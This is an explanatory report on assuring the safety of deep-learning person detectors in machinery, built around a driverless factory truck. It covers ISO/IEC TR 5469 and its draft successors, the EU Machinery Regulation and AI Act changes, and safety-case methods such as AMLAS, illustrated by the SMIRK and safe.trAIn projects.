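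At least one company sells a certified safety sensor based on AI. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind. The sensor detects people near machines such as presses and robots. According to the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník, TÜV issued the certificate, and the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one.

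Invanta's announcement does not give the sensor's detection range, failure rate or permitted lighting, or explain how the assessors judged the trained network. The certificate is evidence that an AI-based sensor can pass an assessment at SIL 1, the lowest level, but the announcement does not show other developers how to do the same. SIL 1 is also too low for the truck's person detection. Invanta said in 2025 that it was working on higher levels.

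## Standards and laws written for AI in machines

The certificate for Invanta's camera sensor refers to the European edition of IEC 61508, whose current version dates from 2010 and has no requirements written for trained networks. Standards committees are now drafting such requirements, and the European Union has passed laws on AI in machines. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But once the European Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

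### Classifying AI by its role and by how well engineers can check it

The technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives advice and sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help to develop safety functions. It classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes how the AI could affect safety (the examples are invented):

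| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | the camera network triggers the stop that protects people |
| A2 | works inside the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions | a network warns technicians about a dirty lens |
| B1 | helps to develop a function that makes automatic decisions | a coding assistant writes part of the braking software |
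| B2 | helps to develop a function that makes no automatic decisions | a coding assistant writes the fault display |
| C | stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | the network slows the truck early, and a laser scanner protects people |
| D | stays outside and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation | a network on another computer counts pallets |

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods to demonstrate the properties that safety requires, and developers can find such methods. No such methods are known for class III.

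A developer classifying the camera truck's detector would start with its role. The detector is at level A1 if people depend on it to stop the truck. If the truck also has a safety laser scanner, the detector moves to level C, because the detector's mistakes affect only how often the scanner has to intervene.

The detector cannot meet class I, because nobody can write a complete requirement for what a person looks like. To decide between classes II and III, the developer lists the properties the detector needs, such as detecting people at 2 metres in every kind of light in the operating domain, and looks for a method that could demonstrate each one. TR 5469 divides this work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from data and human knowledge, and using the model to produce outputs. For kneeling workers, the developer might propose a data specification for the first stage, tests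 on new people for the second and a runtime monitor for the third.

The pedestrian detector in TR 5469's worked example is in class II, and the truck's detector probably is too. But this classification depends on the developer and the assessor agreeing that the proposed methods are good enough. A sceptical assessor could point out that showing a low enough failure rate would take 15 million encounters without a failure, and put the same detector in class III.

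The class also depends on the problem the network solves. ISO/IEC explain that a model can be transparent and complete enough for existing standards when engineers understand the scientific relationship behind it. CERN's cooling-tower network, which engineers could test on every rounded input, might qualify for class I if its developers fixed its faults.

### Drafts that would turn the advice into requirements

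ISO and IEC are developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. DIN, the German standards body, says part 1 is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so it would not replace IEC 61508.

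The series was still incomplete in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April. National standards bodies can still ask for substantial changes to a committee draft.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is also a draft. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2026 for a draft for countries to vote on and early 2027 for publication.

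Draft part 1 brings the three technology classes into the standard itself. According to the scope that IEC circulated in 2025, it applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which says that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware running such software. Engineers could therefore calculate how often the truck's chip corrupts a score, but part 1 would give them no way to justify the score itself if it came from a class III network.

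The scope of draft part 3, which covers software, includes class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon without stating whether the part applies to them. This wording looks like an editing error, so developers should not read it as permitting or banning those classes. The IEC refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440 is complete, developers of class II software will also have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

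### What the standards for cars and aircraft add

ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a network runs as designed but fails to detect a kneeling worker in glare. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and discover more of the unknown ones. The camera truck's incident at the customer's factory would turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one.

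ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and covers data sets, safety analysis and measures after release.

Machine builders can borrow methods from both documents. TR 5469 already does so to some extent, since it refers to the machine-learning material in ISO 21448 and takes some of its examples from cars. However, conforming to a car standard would give the truck's manufacturer no legal presumption of safety, because neither document is a harmonised standard for machinery.

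For aircraft, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It focuses on networks that, like the truck's, learn from labelled data before release and don't change afterwards. It separates the design of the trained model from its implementation on the aircraft's computer, and links the two with a precise description of the model. The truck's developers could use such a description when they convert their network for the chip.

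| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles | published 2022 |
| TR 5469 | all industries, advice only | published January 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | published 2024 |
| TS 22440, part 3 | all industries | committee draft, April 2026 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | all industries | draft, publication expected early 2027 |

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The most important law for the truck in Europe is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. The date applies to each truck rather than each model, so a truck first sold on 25 January 2027 has to comply even if the manufacturer sold identical ones in December 2026.

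The Regulation requires that errors in the logic of a control system do not lead to hazardous situations. Any trained network will sometimes be wrong, so the truck can meet this requirement only if something other than the network prevents those errors from hurting people. The same annex makes an exception for objectives that the state of the art cannot meet, but the machine must still come as close to them as possible. A manufacturer who relied on a camera alone would find it hard to use this exception, because safety laser scanners are already on the market.

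A driverless truck must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. The risk assessment may show that it needs both.

Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and space and be correctable at all times. They must record data on the decisions of their safety software, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.

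### When an outside body has to assess the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer can check compliance, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark without outside help. A two-part annex lists the exceptions.

Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

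Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Their manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements.

The Regulation defines a safety component as one that a company sells independently. The outcome for a camera detector therefore depends on how it reaches the market as well as on whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving:

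| | Self-evolving | Not self-evolving |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | notified body | notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything |
| Detector built into the truck by its manufacturer | notified body, for the detector only | manufacturer can assess it |

The article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised standards for machinery dealt with AI yet. A company that sells an AI camera sensor separately would therefore need a notified body in either case. The truck's manufacturer builds the detector in-house, so whether an outsider has to examine it depends on what "self-evolving" means.

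In type-examination, a common procedure, the notified body studies the technical documents and a sample of the product. If the manufacturer has not used harmonised standards, the body has to judge whether the chosen alternative meets the legal requirements. For the truck, it would have to decide how many pictures of kneeling workers are enough, with no official figure for comparison.

### Whether a network with frozen weights is self-evolving

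The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". In an article on the website of Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire, a director at the testing company Intertek, argues that the term includes networks whose weights no longer change after release. He reasons that the network's behaviour evolved during training and that the law is meant to address the resulting unpredictability. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit from this reading. The article refers to expert interpretations without identifying them and cites no provision that supports its conclusion.

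The purpose of the list gives Balaire some support. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards or involves uncertain methods of risk assessment. A person detector with frozen weights fits these criteria quite well. A worker it misses is in the same danger whether or not its weights can change later.

The Regulation's wording suggests that training alone does not make a network self-evolving, since the law could otherwise have referred simply to machine learning. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) understands the Regulation's terms as descriptions of autonomy and self-learning, and gives the example of a robot that gets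 better at avoiding obstacles through experience.

Other passages also describe the evolution as happening after the sale. The preamble to the same law, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), describes machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that might arise during the product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour. The truck's behaviour does not evolve in this way, because only the manufacturer can replace its weights.

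The narrower reading therefore fits the text better, and a frozen network probably does not count. Manufacturers cannot yet rely on this reading, because the Commission has not published its guidance on this question. IBF Solutions' article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a group of experts endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. In October, the guide's editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions. The finished guide will not be legally binding, but notified bodies and authorities are likely to follow it.

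### How machinery left the AI Act's direct requirements

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied directly to AI safety components in machinery if the Machinery Regulation required an outside assessment, so manufacturers of such machinery would have had to comply with both laws.

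The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, mainly the rule for classifying systems as high-risk and the final provisions, so the technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It will do this through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without a full legislative procedure, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block them. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

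| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 takes machinery out of the direct high-risk requirements |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | deadline for the added AI requirements to apply |

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months without the added requirements. If harmonised standards under the AI Act appear during that time, manufacturers can use them to show that their high-risk AI systems meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements.

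The added requirements cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and Mahler links the role of notified bodies to the Act's scope. Under the 2024 rule, a safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment. If a detector with frozen weights built into the truck does not need one, the new requirements may not cover it, even though people depend on it.

The 2026 law also clarified what counts as a safety component. AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. For example, if a certified scanner protects everyone in the aisle, a network that only makes the truck's journey smoother probably falls outside the definition.

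### The argument over double regulation

Machine builders' associations, including Germany's VDMA, objected to what they called double regulation. A company might have had to assess an AI component under the AI Act, then again as part of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The burden would have fallen mostly on small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 98% of the sector according to the preamble to the Machinery Regulation. Standards for the AI Act were also late, so companies could not use them to prepare.

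The overlap was smaller than this suggests. As the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 acknowledges, the AI Act already let companies build its checks into their existing risk and quality management. The Act also covered dangers specific to AI that general product laws do not address in detail. For example, it might have required evidence about the quality of the truck's training images, while the Machinery Regulation requires only a description of the data and the processes used.

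Trade unions objected that simplification could weaken the protection of workers. The stated aim is an equivalent level of protection, but EUROGIP points out that the result will depend on what the Commission's delegated acts contain. The list of articles those acts must reflect omits some protections, including the AI Act's requirement that employers inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The delegated acts will also add health and safety requirements, whereas the AI Act protects fundamental rights too. For example, a truck camera that films people all day can affect their privacy without endangering them physically, although data protection law still applies to it.

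The industry's complaint about duplicated paperwork was reasonable, and a single set of rules should simplify the truck's assessment. The unions have a stronger case on timing, because the old requirements are gone and their replacements do not yet exist.

### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's AI provisions. Federal law instead requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Manufacturers of driverless trucks usually follow a voluntary standard, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, and customers may require it in their contracts. After an accident, a court could consider whether the manufacturer followed the standard.

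South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and places duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI. The fields it names include energy, health care and transport, but not factory machinery as such. The country's occupational safety law still mainly governs the safety of machines at work.

### What the truck's manufacturer would have to show in 2027

A manufacturer who sells the truck in the EU after 20 January 2027 needs a technical file that shows how it meets each relevant requirement of the Machinery Regulation. For the deep-learning component, the main items would be:

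| Requirement | Evidence for the truck |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment, including planned software updates | analysis of missed people and of planned retraining |
| Protection of people around a driverless machine | a detection distance of 2 metres, with tests of the complete braking sequence |
| No hazardous situations from faults or errors in the control system | test results, monitors and protection against hardware faults |
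| Description of the system's capabilities and limits, its data, and its development and testing | the operating domain, the data specification, and results by posture, clothing and light |
| Protection of safety-critical software and data against corruption | checks that detect an altered model file |
| Record of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload | the exact model and firmware on each truck |
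| Remote supervision, where relevant | a way for a supervisor to receive alerts and stop the truck |

The test results should come from the converted network running on the truck's own chip. Authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic of the safety software if they need it to check compliance. Since they would learn little from the weights, the manufacturer should expect questions about the data and test results.

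A certified laser scanner makes most of this manageable, because its certificate covers the detection of people up to the required performance level d. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. The manufacturer still has to show that the scanner suits the truck's speed and brakes, and that the network cannot interfere with it.

If the truck relies on the camera alone, the manufacturer has to justify performance level d for the network without a harmonised AI standard to follow. TR 5469 can help structure the evidence, but it does not set a threshold for passing. The manufacturer would be prudent to ask a notified body for an assessment, even if it believes frozen weights make one unnecessary.

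Manufacturers need to plan for updates before the first sale. A manufacturer might retrain the network a year later to recognise new orange overalls, and install it on trucks already in use. The Regulation does not count this as a "substantial modification" if the original risk assessment covered such updates. An unplanned update is a substantial modification if it increases a risk so much that the truck needs new protective measures, such as an added scanner. Whoever makes that change then has to carry out a new conformity assessment.

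## Building a safety case for a deep-learning component

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the truck, the manufacturer has to explain why the items in the technical file, such as a sensor certificate, test results and timing measurements, together show that the truck is safe enough.

An assessor using a checklist confirms that the developers took certain steps, such as reaching 100% branch coverage. A single picture of an empty aisle can achieve full branch coverage for the truck's network, so the assessor could correctly tick that item without any evidence of how the truck behaves towards people. In a safety case, the developers have to state which claim the coverage figure supports and why, so the assessor can reject their reasoning even if the figure is correct.

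*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of drawing such an argument, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. Developers attach context and assumptions to the claims, and the argument holds only while these are true. If the truck's case assumes a dry floor, it provides no assurance on a wet one, even if the truck would stop in time.

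### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) of the University of York set out a process for building these arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. At the end of each of its six stages, developers fill in a template to create part of the argument. AMLAS mainly covers networks that, like the truck's, learn from labelled data before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

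Scoping produces the component's safety requirements, which do not mention machine learning. For the truck, one requirement might be to detect any person in the path at 2 metres or more. A laser scanner beside the camera would reduce what the network has to achieve, so an assessor would examine how the developers divided the work between the scanner and the network. AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole truck are correct, and the evidence for this belongs in the truck's own safety case.

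In the requirements stage, developers translate these into measurable targets for the network's performance and robustness. An assessor would challenge the link between the target and the hazard, because limiting missed detections to 1% of pictures does not limit how many people the truck fails to detect. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria. EU rail rules, for example, allow simplified approval of computer vision whose functions and interfaces are similar to a human driver's. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) therefore provides 711 measurements of how quickly, and at what distance, train drivers react to obstacles. A truck manufacturer could measure forklift drivers in the same way.

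The data stage produces data requirements, a log of how the team collected and altered the pictures, and three data sets. Developers train the network on the development data and compare candidate networks on the internal test data. Other people collect the verification data to try to make the network fail, and the developers never see it. An assessor would look for missing groups and unreliable labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a kidney-failure model whose training data was 93.6% male patients. In another case, the measured errors of an eye-disease model fell by 30% when specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

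Learning produces the trained network, its internal test results and a log of the reasons for choices such as the network's design. An assessor would want to know how many networks the team tried, because if the team chose the best of fifty on the internal test data, its score is probably partly due to luck.

For verification, people independent of the developers run at least one test or proof for every requirement. An assessor would check their independence and whether the results apply to conditions in the factory. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof covering pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how well a network works in rain.

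The deployment stage of AMLAS produces integration test results and a log of the errors the team expects from the network, so that the rest of the system can respond to them. An assessor would ask how closely any simulator resembles the factory and whether the monitors catch the logged errors. AMLAS largely leaves it to the developers to show that the test platform represents the real device and that the component stays safe in use, which are two of the hardest claims to support.

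### SMIRK, an openly published case

Swedish researchers and companies built SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars, to try out AMLAS. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system's software and data, along with the complete 34-item safety case for its machine-learning component.

SMIRK runs in a driving simulator. Its operating domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. When the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does.

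The monitor is meant to prevent needless braking, which the team rated as a serious hazard because the driver cannot counteract it. A second network compresses the image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Because this network was trained on pictures of pedestrians, it should reconstruct a cone less accurately, and the monitor rejects any image with a reconstruction error above 0.004.

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures. Each appeared in 616 scenarios, and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, appeared in 20 each. The team used three figures for development and two for internal tests. For verification it kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the verification, which used 208,884 images:

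| Requirement | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also located pedestrians to within 12.8 centimetres, where the requirement allowed 50. In the system tests, the network took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, under the limit of 100.

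The last row of the table shows that, with the monitor switched on, SMIRK failed on more than the 1% of sequences its requirement allows. It passed the test only because the test accepted failures in up to 3% of sequences. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

The monitor also caused most of the misses within 80 metres. With the monitor, misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 67,600 images, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. None of the three figures used in development was a construction worker, so the monitor may have rejected this one as an unfamiliar object because of its clothing. Once the monitor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later images, so a single mistake can prevent the car from braking at all. The results list the construction worker under "male pedestrians", which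 makes this weakness easy to overlook.

If SMIRK's monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the car's driver can still brake. Nobody can do that in a driverless truck, so its monitor would have to stop the truck when it detects something unfamiliar.

For the system tests, the team used pairwise testing to reduce 2,430 possible combinations to 25 pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian. Both collisions counted as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK never braked for a basic shape.

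The safety case covers only the component's behavior on this simulated road. The road contains only scripted objects, so the network had little training in telling people from other objects. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The team took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in simulation, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real car, and expect that adapting the case for one would change the data and deployment parts most.

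### Driverless regional trains

Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens observe in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025) that SMIRK's safety case is huge for such restricted conditions, and that it is still unclear whether it is complete. They describe a different approach, which comes from safe.trAIn, a German project that ran from 2022 to March 2025. The project developed methods for showing that a driverless regional train can safely detect people and large obstacles on the track.

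The safe.trAIn team started from a list of known problems with AI, such as wrong labels and lack of robustness. It divided each problem into goals for the train, turned the goals into measurable requirements and looked for evidence that the train's AI met them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. Setting thresholds for the requirements took expert judgement, because it is often unclear how much a problem such as wrong labels affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists may not be complete.

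The team found suitable methods for many of the problems, including wrong labels, unrepresentative data and overfitting. It could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, or with unreliable behaviour in rare situations, and it did not address the network's uncertainty. The same gap between synthetic and real data limits SMIRK's case, and an industrial project with more partners and a realistic application had not solved it by 2025.

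*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), Siemens Mobility's final report on its part of the project, states that the partners never intended to produce a complete safety case. They planned to demonstrate the approach in a virtual test environment because test runs in regular rail traffic take a lot of effort and are possible only to a limited extent. The report also notes that no rules exist for assessing such a system.

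Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented a later project on 8 September 2026, after successful tests of automated operation with a Mireo train. Global Railway Review describes the project's contribution to approval as groundwork for future processes, so the demonstration is evidence of technical feasibility, not of a finished safety case.

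### A fragment of the truck's case

Suppose the truck relies on its camera alone. The top claim might be: "In its stated operating domain, release 7 of the truck fails dangerously to stop for a person less than once per million hours." Three claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects people at 2 metres or more | 3,000 independent encounters, run on the truck's own chip, with nobody missed | the test is too short |
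| A detection stops the truck before it touches the person | timing records, bench tests and 200 braking runs towards a dummy | worn brakes or a wet floor |
| The monitor stops the truck when the network cannot be trusted | tests with a dirty lens, glare and unfamiliar clothing | misses in pictures that look ordinary |

Detection is the weakest part of the safety case. With no misses in 3,000 encounters, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, which is 5,000 times the limit in the top claim. Even if the monitor caught 60% of the misses, the rate of uncaught misses could be 2,000 times the limit.

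The developers can repair the argument by adding a certified laser scanner. The detection claim is then that the scanner detects anyone in its protective field and that the network cannot block the stop. A certificate and fault-injection tests can support this claim. The argument would probably be weakest for a person the scanner cannot detect, such as someone leaning into the aisle above its measuring plane.

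### Changing the component after release

A year later, the manufacturer wants to retrain the network for new orange overalls. AMLAS requires the deployment stage again for every update, and a retrained network also needs new learning and verification evidence. Other changes affect different parts of the case:

| Change | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | data checks, all tests and proofs of the network, conversion tests, fault injection and closed-loop tests |
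| New converter or calibration pictures | all tests of the converted network on the truck's chip, timing and fault injection |
| New runtime | the same tests on the chip, including timing |
| New threshold, same network | a new count of misses and needless stops from the stored scores, and closed-loop tests |
| New hall, same software | scoping, data requirements and tests with pictures from that hall |

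The move to a new hall is easy to overlook because no file changes, but the original claims may not hold there.

Test evidence applies only to the combination of parts that the team tested. The team can identify that combination in a release record, which contains a hash of each part: the images and labels, training code and settings, weights, calibration images, converter, runtime, threshold and firmware. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and the number almost certainly changes if the file does. Every test report includes the hash of the release record. At start-up, the truck's software compares the installed files with the record and prevents driving if they differ. For example, the truck won't drive if the team tested runtime 2.1 but the factory installed 2.2.

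The safety case needs version control too, because developers have to update it when data sets or performance figures change (*E-LENS*, 2025). The safe.trAIn team used Git and generated some of its evidence automatically.

Field data can show when a claim stops being true. UL 4600, a US standard for safety cases for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. On a truck with a scanner, a useful indicator is how often the scanner stops the truck for a person the network gave a low score. The manufacturer should keep the pictures from these events, from monitor alarms and from needless stops. It also needs a random sample of other pictures, because some mistakes cause no stop or alarm.

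The truck should also count its operating hours and its encounters with people. If the case assumes five encounters an hour but a busy warehouse has twenty, the same miss rate causes four times as many failures per hour.

Before releasing an update, the team can repeat its picture-by-picture comparison of the old and new networks on pictures recorded in the field. Hawkins and colleagues also describe shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in real conditions while an established one stays in control.

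Makers of medical devices can agree some updates in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To do this, they submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

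A similar plan for the truck might allow new pictures of work clothes but no change to the network's design or to the truck's speed limit or operating domain. It could reject any update that misses more people in any posture or clothing group than the current release. The EU's Machinery Regulation also makes planned updates easier, but if the manufacturer assessed the truck itself, no outside body has agreed that the plan's tests are strict enough.

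### Criticisms and replies

People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so they may overlook evidence that it is not. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that work on the aircraft's safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that it was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

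For each claim in a safety case, developers can list reasons it might be false, often called defeaters, then rebut each one with evidence or leave it visibly open. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both work this way. For SMIRK, a useful defeater would have been that the monitor might reject people in unfamiliar clothes. The construction worker's results would have confirmed it, and the team would have had to respond.

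Developers can only record doubts that occur to them. UL 4600 helps by providing long lists of common pitfalls and topics that a safety case has to address, and developers must justify leaving out any required item. The standard does not set a detection rate that counts as safe. An assessor still has to judge the answers, because developers could respond to each item with a stock sentence and turn the case back into a checklist.

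Critics also say that nobody can calculate how much confidence a case deserves. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of three claims, and that the top claim is true if all three are. Confidence in the top claim is then at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%, even if the doubts are related. With 20 such claims, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Neither figure accounts for a claim that the developers forgot to include.

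Some researchers calculate numerical values for risk or for confidence in a safety case. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes how to compute confidence values across a safety case and link them to data from operation. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated the risk for a slow driverless freight train and found that high confidence in its obstacle detection could be justified. Their design has three modules with two detection channels each, and the calculation treats the modules as independent, which may be too optimistic if they share training data. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed earlier methods for quantifying confidence and showed that these methods can give implausible results. Such numbers are therefore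 more useful for finding weak claims than for deciding whether to release a truck.

Assessors may also lack the machine-learning knowledge to challenge a case. Even SMIRK's developers spent a lot of time agreeing on what counted as a false detection, because a box that covers too little of a real pedestrian counts as one. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that safety engineers, AI specialists and experts in the application set the thresholds together, and an assessment team could have the same mix of skills. Software can help by finding claims without evidence, but it may not detect that a threshold is too low. A careful reader without special training could still find some errors, such as the mismatch between SMIRK's 1% requirement and its 3% test limit, if the developer discloses both figures.
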